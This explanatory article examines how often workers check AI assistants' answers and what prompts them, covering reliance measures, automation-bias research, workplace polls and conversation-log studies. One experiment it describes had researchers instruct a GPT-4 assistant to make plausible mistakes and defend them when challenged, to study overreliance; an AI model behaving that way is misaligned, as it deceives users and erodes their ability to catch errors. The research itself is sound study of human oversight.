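# Whether people check AI answers at work, and what prompts them to

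## What checking an AI answer means and how it is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use these assistants at work to look things up, draft documents, analyse data and write code. Some answers are wrong. An answer may contain a claim that no source supports (a hallucination), repeat outdated information, or reflect misleading instructions hidden in a document. Wrong answers usually read as fluently as right ones, so employers and the makers of the assistants tell users to check the answers.

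In a hypothetical example, an analyst asks an AI assistant for the size of the European market for commercial heat pumps. The assistant replies that the market was worth €4.2 billion last year, up 11% from €3.6 billion, and links to an industry report. The easiest useful check is to reread the answer with a calculator. Growth from 3.6 to 4.2 is nearly 17%, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. Opening the report would show whether it contains the €4.2 billion figure and whether that figure is in euros, for last year and for commercial units only, but not whether the report is reliable. For that, the analyst needs a second source, a rough calculation from units sold and average price, or a colleague who covers the sector. Asking the assistant whether it is sure takes five seconds, but this relies on the model that made the mistake to detect it.

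All of these acts are checking, or verification, which means anything a person does to find out whether an AI answer is right. Cross-checking is the narrower act of comparing the answer with another source, such as a document, a search result, a colleague or a second AI model. Tidying the assistant's prose before pasting it into a slide does not count as checking.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on an AI answer or adopting it, as the analyst does by putting the €4.2 billion into the slide. Overreliance is adopting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance is adopting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. None of these terms refers to checking. An analyst who pastes in a correct figure without checking it has still relied appropriately, by luck, and one who spends an hour checking a wrong figure and then uses it has still overrelied.

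*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the definition above as a common one but adds that the literature does not define the term well. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses a much stricter definition, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. A team can therefore reject most of the AI's wrong answers and still not meet this definition.

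Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, beliefs lead to attitudes, then to intentions, and finally to behaviour, which here is reliance. Factors such as workload, self-confidence and lack of time can intervene along the way. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but still sees the adviser's recommendation as the best option available.

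In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), so their questionnaire answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. Participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report less reliance.

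*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people checked an assistant's responses less without trusting it more. The experiment gave 180 online participants everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment, and responses that language models had written in advance. Half of the participants first answered two clarifying questions from the assistant. That half spent less time reviewing the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including responses that broke a stated requirement. General trust in the assistant did not differ between the groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the difference in checking.

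### Where the problem was first studied

Psychologists were studying how people monitor automated systems in control rooms and cockpits decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator watches for faults. The company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators who only watch also lose the skill and the feel for the process that they need to recognise a fault. Managers made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The half-hour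 limit does not affect an analyst reading a single AI answer about heat pumps, but the other problems largely apply, particularly if the analyst asked the assistant because they knew little about the subject.

Automation bias, a term from aviation research, is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of computerised cockpits and described automated cues as a shortcut that replaces the active search for information. They distinguished omission errors, in which the crew misses a problem because the system did not report it, from commission errors, in which the crew acts on a wrong prompt. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) cites a study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the fault for them. Lee and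 See describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours with a faulty navigation system before running aground. They also describe the opposite failure, in which paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

### The judge-advisor experiment

To measure how advice affects a decision, a researcher has to know what the person would have decided without it. The standard design, the judge-advisor system, comes from older research on advice between people. Here the participant is the judge and the AI is the advisor.

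1. The participant answers a question alone, often with a confidence rating.
2. The participant sees the AI's advice on the same question.
3. The participant gives a final answer, keeping the first one or changing it.

The researcher knows the correct answer, so they can mark the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer as right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two main ways of labelling these combinations, with ten studies using each. The older way is based only on the advice and the final answer. The newer one, from Schemmer and colleagues, also includes the first answer.

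| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Label without the first answer | Label with the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance |
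| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four rows in which the AI merely confirms or shares the person's first verdict. If the analyst already believed the market was worth €4.2 billion and the assistant agrees, nobody can tell whose judgement put the number in the slide. The remaining four rows yield two ratios:

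*Relative AI reliance* = cases in which the person switches to the right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

*Relative self-reliance* = cases in which the person holds firm ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is best. A low first ratio means underreliance and a low second ratio means overreliance.

Schemmer and colleagues used both measures in an experiment. They asked 200 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants, to sort 16 hotel reviews into genuine and fake. The advice came from a simple text classifier, not a chatbot, and the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. Among participants who saw only the advice, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. The researchers take the second figure as a sign that people could tell wrong advice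 from right.

That reading is hard to accept, because participants switched about equally often whether the advice was right or wrong. A self-reliance of 71.9% means that they gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time, and they gave up a wrong answer for right advice 29.6% of the time. Somebody who ignored the advice's content and changed three answers in ten at random would score almost the same. A second group, whose interface highlighted the words behind the classifier's prediction, switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, so they distinguished somewhat between the two. Neither ratio means much without the other, because a person who never changes an answer gets a perfect score for self-reliance.

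Combining responses to right and wrong advice into one score can also hide whether people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so there was no evidence that explanations helped them spot errors.

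The design is awkward for office work because it requires a first answer, and the analyst asked the assistant because they had none. Committing to a view first may also change how a person looks at advice. Where the answer is a number, researchers often use another measure, the weight on advice, which is the distance from the first estimate to the final one as a fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the AI's. An analyst who guessed €3 billion, was shown €5 billion and settled on €4 billion would score 0.5. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, mention it as a frequent alternative, though they used the two ratios in their own experiment with 302 online workers. The weight on advice still requires a first guess, and it doesn't show whether changing the estimate was wise.

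The studies' samples and methods are also a limitation. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or online crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Most tasks had two possible answers, one of them correct. A market summary with twelve claims, nine of them correct, does not fit that format, and Raees and Papangelis found little work on how to score such output.

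### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys reach people in real jobs and can cover checks that leave no trace, such as asking a colleague. But they record what people believe, or would like to believe, about themselves. In a simulator study described by Aviation Today, almost all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message on the alert display, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

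A more recent study by Zheng and colleagues provides a weaker example of this. Of its 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compare options and check details when they work with AI. In a pilot for the study, 21 other people each reviewed one response that broke a stated requirement and one that contradicted its source. Six identified the broken requirement and one identified the contradiction. The pilot involved different people, who worked for a small fee on decisions that were not their own, so the contrast does not show that the 143 misreported their own behavior. But it does make their answers a poor estimate of what a researcher would have seen them do.

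Conversation records, the stored exchanges between users and an assistant, do not rely on people describing their own behavior. Researchers can use them to count how often users question an answer or ask for a source. But the records do not show checks made outside the chat. If an analyst reads the answer, opens the industry report in another tab and finds the right figure there, the record looks the same as if the analyst had checked nothing. The records also rarely include the user's own answer from before they saw the AI's. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), an analysis of student conversations with ChatGPT, explains that without this first answer, a person who appears to follow correct advice may already have agreed with it.

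Software that logs clicks, scrolling and window switches can fill part of the gap. A click on a source link shows that the page opened, but researchers have to infer whether the analyst read it, found the right table or noticed that the figure was in dollars. They also have to infer what forty seconds without any input means.

Think-aloud studies, in which people say what they are thinking as they work, come closest to capturing the reasoning behind a check, but they also disturb that reasoning. In pilot tests for *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), unsupervised participants stopped talking, while supervised participants had the added mental load of talking as they worked. A person who has to explain each step to an observer may well check more than usual.

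Researchers know for certain which answers are wrong only in experiments, where they plant the errors themselves. They can also randomly assign people to different versions of an interface to learn what causes behavior to change. However, the task is artificial and often has no consequences for the participant. Experiments most often report whether the person adopted the wrong answer, which doesn't show whether the person checked it. One participant in Liu and colleagues' study disagreed with the assistant, discussed the reasons with it, and was convinced. This participant did check the answer, though poorly, but the final score doesn't distinguish that from blind copying.

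### Behavioural signs of overreliance

Liu and colleagues wanted to detect overreliance from people's behaviour while they were still working. They recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, and gave them a search engine and a chat assistant built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The assistant was instructed to make plausible mistakes and defend them if challenged. Participants had up to 15 minutes for each of three tasks. In the first, they ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert. In the second, they summarised a 700-word science article, for which the assistant had 11 planted errors. In the third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen, for which it had 20 planted errors.

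For the summary and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that survived into the participant's final text. For the ranking, the researchers compared how far each person strayed from an expert ranking with the assistant and without it. They then cut the logs of mouse and keyboard activity into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, had software group similar stretches, and looked for groups that went with high or low scores. Five patterns came out:

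- **Copying and pasting.** In the trip task, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- **Reading the task first.** Some people began by scrolling through the task page and pausing over it before they turned to the assistant. This pattern never appeared in the groups with high overreliance.
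- **Going back to the assistant.** In the ranking task, high-overreliance participants looked at the assistant's answer again for every item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Others read it once and then finished the ranking on their own.
- **Coarse or fine editing.** High overreliance went with fast scrolling to an obvious spot on the page and one long paste, low overreliance with small corrections to particular words.
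- **Hesitating, then giving in.** Nine participants in the ranking task stopped for a long time, typed and retyped a follow-up question such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and then accepted the assistant's reply.

The last pattern is the most informative about checking. These people suspected an error, but they asked only the AI that had made it.

The others need more caution. Pasting is linked to overreliance partly because a pasted summary includes the planted errors. Someone who wrote most of the summary alone would score low on overreliance without having noticed any mistakes. The researchers also pushed people towards the assistant by telling them to use it and making the tasks hard enough that they would need it to finish in time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation or not knowing that models make things up could produce the same behaviour, and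 that they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. None of the five patterns is itself a check against another source, such as searching the web to test a claim.

### How many errors get through

Employers ultimately care about how many wrong answers reach the finished work. That number depends on how often the assistant is wrong, what share of its wrong answers the user checks, and how often those checks find the error (the detection rate). Multiplying the share checked by the detection rate gives the catch rate, which is the share of all wrong answers that the user finds.

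*Errors that pass* = error rate × (1 − share of wrong answers checked × detection rate)

Suppose the analyst collects 100 figures from the assistant and 10 are wrong. The analyst checks half of the wrong ones, and 60% of those checks detect the error. The catch rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the analyst catches 3 errors and misses 7. If the analyst checks 80% of the wrong figures instead, the catch rate rises to 0.48, so the analyst catches 4.8 errors on average and misses 5.2. Even checking every figure would let 4 errors through. If the analyst still checked only half of the wrong figures, raising the detection rate from 60% to 96% would also catch 4.8 errors on average.

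The calculation assumes that the detection rate stays the same when people check more, which may not be true. An analyst who has to check 80 figures in an afternoon instead of 50 will probably look at each one less closely. The formula also uses the share of wrong answers that people check, which can differ greatly from the share of all answers they check. Someone good at spotting suspicious figures might check only 20 of 100 and still cover 8 of the 10 wrong ones, while someone picking at random would have to check about 80 to cover as many.

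Most experiments observe only people's finished work, not how they checked it. In the pilot by Zheng and colleagues, 6 of 21 people (29%) identified the broken requirement and 1 of 21 (5%) identified the factual error. Hardly anyone may have compared the response with its source, or many may have done so and overlooked the discrepancy. People would need a reason to open the source in the first case and an easier way to compare it with the response in the second.

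Checking can also produce false alarms, which the formula leaves out. A false alarm is a sound answer that the user marks as wrong or suspicious. If the analyst also checks half of the 90 correct figures and wrongly rejects one in fifteen of those, the analyst loses 3 correct figures while catching the 3 wrong ones.

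## How often people check: workplace surveys and conversation records

To estimate a catch rate, an employer has to know what share of AI answers people check. Researchers have tried to measure this by surveying workers and by searching stored conversations for replies that question an answer. The published survey figures seem to contradict each other, largely because the questions are worded differently. In one survey, two-thirds of employees had used AI output without evaluating it, while in another, nearly nine in ten respondents said they verify it first.

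### The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey

The largest of these surveys, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, paid for the research, and the university team ran it independently. Fieldwork began in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, and ended the following January. The sample included more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*.

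In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 66% of employees reported using AI output in their work without evaluating it, and 56% reported making mistakes in their work because of AI.

The phrase "have used" covers both a person who never checks anything and a careful person who once pasted in a paragraph unread. The 66% figure shows how many people have skipped a check, but not how often they skip one. Later versions make this sound more like a habit than the figure supports. Gillespie and colleagues write in the summary of their full report that two in three employees report "relying on AI output without evaluating the information it provides". Desmarais (2025) wrote in Euronews that most employees "admit they don't fact-check its results before using it at work".

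The other 34% of employees did not report ever using AI output without evaluating it. Some of them may have had few chances to, because only about a third of employees use AI at work every week. "Evaluating" is also a broad term, so a worker who reads a draft for tone could reasonably claim to have evaluated it without checking any facts.

Among respondents, 47% said they had used AI at work in ways that could be considered inappropriate, while 63% said they had seen other employees do so. People may have understated their own misuse, but the gap could also arise because several employees can witness the same person's misuse.

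### Polls from 2026

Companies that sell software or services have sponsored most of the newer polls. Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report* finds that 35% of US workers rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. In Glean's *The UK's AI policies are stronger than its verification habits*, 70% of British AI users admit to passing on work that they had not adequately verified, did not fully understand or could not confidently defend. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) covers a poll of engineers and students by Omni Calculator, an online calculator website. HCAMag's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* covers a poll by the company Connext Global. SalesTechStar's *Only 17% Say Workplace AI Is Reliable Without Human Oversight* dates that poll to January 2026.

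The table gives the wording as the sponsors or news outlets published it, which may be shorter than the question on the form.

| Survey | Respondents | Sponsor | Published wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Over 32,000 workers, 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | KPMG and the University of Melbourne | Have used AI output in their work without evaluating it | 66% |
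| Resume Now | 1,012 employed US adults, December 2025 | Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder | Review AI output every time | 40% |
| | | | Review it most of the time | 25% |
| | | | Only review it when something seems off | 17% |
| | | | Usually trust it as-is | 18% |
| HCAMag | 1,000 US adults who use AI at work, January 2026 | Connext Global | AI needs attention almost every time | 28% |
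| | | | AI needs attention sometimes | 54% |
| Allwork.Space | Over 400 US engineers and students, published February 2026 | Omni Calculator | Verify outputs before relying on them | Nearly 90% |
| Glean | 1,500 UK digital workers, 2026 | Glean, which sells a workplace AI platform | Sometimes ship AI-assisted work they haven't fully checked | 37% |
| | | | At least one of several such behaviours | 70% |

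Resume Now's 35% appears to be the sum of the last two answers in its survey. "Rarely or only occasionally" is a poor label for people who review output when something seems off, because they may still review most of the wrong answers.

The headline figures from Resume Now (35%) and the Melbourne survey (66%) look far apart mainly because the first is the share of respondents who seldom check AI output and the second is the share who have ever used it without evaluating it. Sixty per cent of Resume Now's respondents do not review AI output every time, which is close to the Melbourne figure.

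Resume Now also does not state who answered its question about reviewing. Only 40% of its respondents said they had used AI tools for work, although 52% said AI plays some role in their typical workweek. If only the 40% answered, the results come from about 400 people. If everyone did, more than half of the answers came from people who say they have never used AI for work.

In Glean's survey, 37% of people said they sometimes pass on work they haven't fully checked, and the figure was almost the same in the United States, at 36%. Glean's 70% is higher because it counts everyone who admitted to at least one of several behaviours. One of the others is delivering work they couldn't explain if asked, which 40% said they sometimes do. If these two habits were unrelated, 62% of people would admit to at least one of them, before counting any other behaviour.

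That 37% is surprisingly low next to the Melbourne survey's 66%, because "fully checked" is a stricter standard than "evaluated" and more people should fall short of it. The word "sometimes" probably explains part of the difference, since someone who lapsed once last year would count under "have used" but hardly under "sometimes". "Ship" also excludes anything workers kept for their own use. The surveys also covered different countries and kinds of worker, and nobody has put both questions to the same people.

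Glean's respondents seem to look at what the AI gives them. In the month before the survey, 77% of the UK workers had corrected or redone AI-assisted work. They reported spending 38% of their AI-related time on supplying missing context, reviewing, debugging and rerunning prompts, slightly more than the 36% they spent using AI to produce the work itself. But people correct drafts for tone and length as well as for false numbers, so neither the 77% nor the 38% measures checking.

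Connext asked how often AI needs attention, not how often workers give it that attention. Someone who believes AI needs attention almost every time may still not provide it when busy. When asked about follow-up work, respondents named editing or fixing (42%) more often than review or approval (34%).

The figure of nearly nine in ten engineers comes from a small specialist group, some of them students, whose work includes calculations they can redo. It also doesn't measure how often they check, so an engineer who verifies one result in five could truthfully answer yes.

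### Sponsors and candour

A sponsor can shape a poll's message without changing the data by choosing which total to publish. Resume Now could have announced that 65% of workers review AI output every time or most of the time. It says Business Insider, CNBC and other outlets have featured its surveys, and a worrying number is more likely to earn that coverage. Glean advises employers to give approved AI tools better access to company information, which nearly describes its own product.

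Another Resume Now poll had a more reassuring result. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported in August 2026 that 97% of US workers turn to their own judgement or to colleagues and managers before AI tools, which leaves about 3% who turn to AI or another automated system first. In the same month, the research and media company Charter surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 16.3% of those without management duties said they trust AI more than their own judgement, compared with 34.8% of managers and 32.8% of executives. Across the whole sample, that comes to about 24%. Charter surveyed only AI users at companies with at least 100 employees, and 41% of its sample were managers and executives, so the choice of respondents explains some of the gap between 3% and 24%. The difference in questions probably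 explains the rest, because a person can consult colleagues first and still trust the AI more.

Neither poll measured checking, and nor did the one SurveyMonkey (2026) ran with the broadcaster CNBC. SurveyMonkey concluded that workers "show no signs of overreliance" because only 6% of AI users go to AI first for a task, while 58% try to figure things out before asking it. But someone who tries to figure things out first can still accept a wrong answer from AI.

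People's willingness to admit something can also change quickly. WalkMe, a software company, has asked US workers in successive years whether they pass off AI-generated work as their own. The share who admitted it fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026, when 2,037 people took part. Workers may have stopped doing it, but *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes WalkMe's own explanation that they are "becoming more comfortable". People who no longer see anything wrong with pasting AI text into a report have less to admit, even if they paste as much as before.

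Workers are more likely to overstate than understate how often they check AI answers. Employers tell staff to check, so "every time" is the respectable answer, and in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues a large majority gave an answer of that kind. The Melbourne and Resume Now figures, which suggest that 34% to 40% of workers always check, are therefore probably too high.

### What users write after an answer

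Conversation records don't depend on people describing their own behaviour candidly. The largest analysis of these records, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), uses English-language exchanges from two collections. ShareChat holds conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users made public between April 2023 and October 2025. WildChat holds ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to the collection. Biswas and Lin used only its US conversations, up to July 2025.

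They paired each AI answer with the user's next message, which produced 489,283 usable pairs from 98,007 conversations. Each pair received one of four labels:

- **Accepting:** the user carries on without visibly questioning the answer. Thanks or explicit agreement are not necessary.
- **Checking:** the user asks for evidence, for the grounds of a claim or for confirmation, without offering a different answer. The analyst with the heat pump figure might ask "Where does the €4.2 billion come from?" or just "Are you sure?"
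- **Challenging:** the user says that the answer is wrong or proposes a correction, such as "The report has €3.9 billion." A message that both asks and corrects goes here.
- **Not qualifying:** the answer contains nothing to check, or the reply doesn't engage with it or is too ambiguous to interpret.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model from Alibaba, assigned the labels after reading the answer, the user's reply and some of the earlier conversation. It put 368,644 pairs into the first three groups. In 28.7% of those pairs, the user checked or challenged the answer. Biswas and Lin call both behaviors scrutiny. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat.

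After a user had accepted an answer, their next reply was a check in 8.2% of cases and a challenge in 10.1%, so checking in the narrower sense is probably less than half of the combined figure. A challenge often results from a check made outside the conversation, such as when an analyst opens an industry report and finds a different number. It can also come from something the user already knew.

One person tested the labels by reviewing 200 replies from each of the three qualifying groups without seeing the model's decision. The reviewer agreed with the model on 92% of the challenges, 89% of the checks and 81% of the acceptances. The 81% figure matters most because acceptances are by far the largest group. If 19% of them are wrong, about 50,000 replies are mislabeled, and Biswas and Lin do not report how many of those were really checks or challenges. They also do not estimate how many checks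 the model missed overall, or whether a second reviewer would have agreed with the first.

A user who checks an answer outside the chat and then types the next question is counted as accepting it. Answers with no reply are left out, so the last answer in a conversation is always missing, even though it is often the one the user takes away.

The conversations also cover homework, hobbies and fiction writing, not just work. People may be more likely to share a conversation in which the assistant made an obvious mistake, which would raise the proportion of challenges in ShareChat.

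### Features of the answer

Biswas and Lin also examined whether answers gave users anything to check. Software searched each answer for phrases that invoke research, reports, experts or another authority, and found them in 31.9% of the qualifying answers. Only 1.33% contained a web address. An answer that mentions "industry reports" without naming one seems to have a source, but users can't look it up.

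The true gap is probably smaller. A person reviewed about 20 of the flagged answers and found that only 67% appealed to an authority. If that rate holds for the whole collection, the share of answers that appeal to an authority falls from 31.9% to about 21%, which is still about 16 times the share with a web address. The records also omit some of what users saw on screen, because the ChatGPT and Gemini exports do not keep source panels as separate data.

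To see which answers users questioned, the researchers fitted a regression for each of 11 features, such as a web address, a hedge or a refusal. In simplified form it is:

log(probability of checking ÷ probability of accepting) = *a* + *b* × feature + controls

The feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. The controls include the topic, the type of request, the AI model, the length of the answer and how far into the conversation it came. Another equation of the same form covers challenging. Raising *e* to the power of *b* gives the relative risk ratio, which is the factor by which the odds of checking rather than accepting are multiplied when the feature is present. The ratio was 1.10 for answers with words of uncertainty. If users checked 10 answers without such words for every 70 they accepted, they would check 11 answers with them for every 70 they accepted.

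| Feature of the answer | Checking vs accepting | Challenging vs accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Words of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Appeal to an authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

(The web address figures come from a version with coarser controls for the AI model, because so few answers had one.)

These ratios don't show that a feature of an answer caused the user's reply. If users who doubt an answer ask for a source, receive a link and keep doubting, links will seem to prompt questions. Experiments that add or remove links handle this problem better. A refusal may draw objections simply because the user didn't get what they wanted.

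The features of an answer predict little about the user's reaction. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model given only those features scored 0.551. A model given the opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation did better, at 0.592, but still predicted poorly.

### A few conversations contain much of the questioning

The 28.7% average describes a typical conversation poorly. Biswas and Lin looked separately at the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges. In the most sceptical tenth, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. About a fifth of the variation in scrutiny was between conversations, and controlling for topic, AI model and similar factors reduced this only slightly.

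Users who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one than users who had just accepted an answer. Most of this difference arose because users were more sceptical throughout some conversations than others. When exchanges were compared within the same conversation, the difference was slightly negative overall, and only 3.9 points in conversations with ten or more qualifying exchanges. The analysis does not establish whether the greater scepticism in some conversations was due to the person, the task or repeated mistakes by the assistant.

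Scepticism varied by topic. The most sceptical group was defined to contain 10% of the longer conversations, but it included 14.0% of those about technical help and 12.4% of those seeking information, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. Code that fails to run gives users a more obvious reason to come back and complain than a paragraph with a wrong date does.

### Finished-looking output

A study by Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, also covers writing and code. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic analysed 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each, all from one week in January 2026. It looked for 11 behaviours that it regards as signs of skilled use, including checking facts, questioning Claude's reasoning and pointing out missing context. A separate classifier for each behaviour, running on the model Claude Sonnet 4, marked it as present or absent in each conversation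 as a whole.

Users refined the work over several exchanges, instead of accepting the first response, in 85.7% of conversations. They told Claude how they wanted it to interact with them in only about 30%. Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code, in 12.3% of conversations.

Users who received an artifact gave more instructions and questioned the result less:

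| Behaviour | Difference in conversations with an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Providing examples | +13.4 |
| Refining over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |

If users had checked facts as often in the sample's 1,209 artifact conversations as in the other conversations, about 45 more of them would have contained a fact-check. This difference of 3.7 percentage points is modest, but larger than chance would easily produce in samples of this size.

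Users questioned Claude's reasoning less in artifact conversations than in others, and shorter conversations can't easily explain the difference. Users who refined their work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as users who did not, partly because a longer exchange offers more occasions to do so. Artifact conversations contained more refinement than the others, so they should have contained more questioning too.

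Anthropic offers several explanations. A polished document or a working app may look finished, so users see no need to question it. The tasks may also depend less on facts, such as designing a web page's layout. Or users may test the product where Anthropic can't see them, by running the code, trying the app or sending the draft to a colleague.

The last explanation is persuasive for code, because running a program is a check, and often a better one than asking Claude about it. It is weaker for documents, because a wrong figure in a document doesn't trigger an error. Separate results for code and documents would help decide between the explanations, but Anthropic reports them as one group. In the records that Biswas and Lin studied, users often questioned technical answers but seldom questioned writing. This is weak evidence, but if the same holds for Claude's users, documents may account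 for more of the missing fact-checks than code does.

### Why no single percentage answers the question

Surveys count people, Biswas and Lin count replies, and Anthropic counts conversations, so the same behaviour produces different percentages. If a user questions one of ten answers in a conversation, only 10% of the replies count as checked, but the whole conversation counts as one in which checking took place.

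In a hypothetical office of ten people, each person gets 20 answers a week from an AI assistant. Four of them check every answer, three check half and three check one in twenty. A pollster could truthfully report that 60% of the staff use AI answers without checking them, that 40% check every time, that 30% hardly ever check, or that everyone checks. Together, the staff check 113 of the 200 answers, or 57%.

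Suppose the four careful people distrust the assistant and ask it only five questions a week. Nobody's checking habits have changed, and every survey result stays the same, but the office now gets 140 answers and checks 53 of them, or 38%. Differences in use this large are realistic. In SurveyMonkey's poll, 21% of workers used AI several times a day, while 34% used it between a few times a week and hardly ever. A survey counts each person equally, although the first group produces far more of the answers that end up in finished work.

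The evidence gives a rough picture of how often people check AI answers. Most workers who use AI say they sometimes use its output unchecked, and a smaller group, 18% in Resume Now's poll, say they usually do. In conversation records, users visibly question about three in ten of the checkable answers they respond to. Many of these figures come from people using the assistants of 2023 to 2025, and people may check less, or differently, now that the models make fewer mistakes.

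None of these surveys or records separates right answers from wrong ones, so they don't show what share of wrong answers people check.

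## How people decide which answers to check

Many people check some AI answers and accept others unchecked. How many errors they catch depends heavily on which answers they check. A simple cost-benefit rule shows when a check is worth making and provides a standard to compare people's choices against.

### When a check pays

A check pays when

*chance of error × detection rate × loss from an error > cost of the check*

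Suppose any figure the analyst takes from the assistant has a 2% chance of being wrong. A check takes ten minutes, which costs £5 at £30 an hour, and finds 60% of errors. A wrong figure that reaches the client costs £500 to put right. The check is therefore worth 0.02 × 0.6 × £500 = £6, which is more than it costs. If a better assistant cuts the chance of error to 1%, the same check is worth only £3, which is less than it costs. The check breaks even at a 1.7% chance of error, or about one wrong figure in 60.

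Over 1,000 figures, the totals look like this:

| Chance of error | Figures checked | Errors that pass | Cost of checks | Loss from errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 20 | £0 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| 2% | All | 8 | £5,000 | £4,000 | £9,000 |
| 1% | None | 10 | £0 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| 1% | All | 4 | £5,000 | £2,000 | £7,000 |

An analyst who follows the rule checks everything from the old assistant and nothing from the new one. Switching to the new assistant cuts the total cost from £9,000 to £5,000, but the number of errors that reach clients rises from 8 to 10, even though the new assistant makes half as many errors as the old one.

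That is a good bargain only if £500 is the right figure for the loss. An average of £500 could mean that 99 errors in 100 cost £50 and the other costs £45,050. An analyst who lets ten errors a year through would let through a £45,050 error about once a decade. Until then, the analyst would see only £50 errors, so a check would seem to be worth 60p on the old assistant's figures and 30p on the new one's, and skipping it would seem sensible.

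The detection rate may also fall as errors become rarer. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech professor who studies how people work with automated systems, compares checking AI with airport security. Screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they easily conclude that nothing is there. If the analyst's detection rate dropped from 60% to 40% with the better assistant, a check would be worth only £2.

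### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on what workers consider when deciding which AI answers to check. The researchers surveyed 319 people on Prolific who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Nearly all used ChatGPT, and 72% were under 35. Each described three real tasks, and the researchers kept 936 of these examples.

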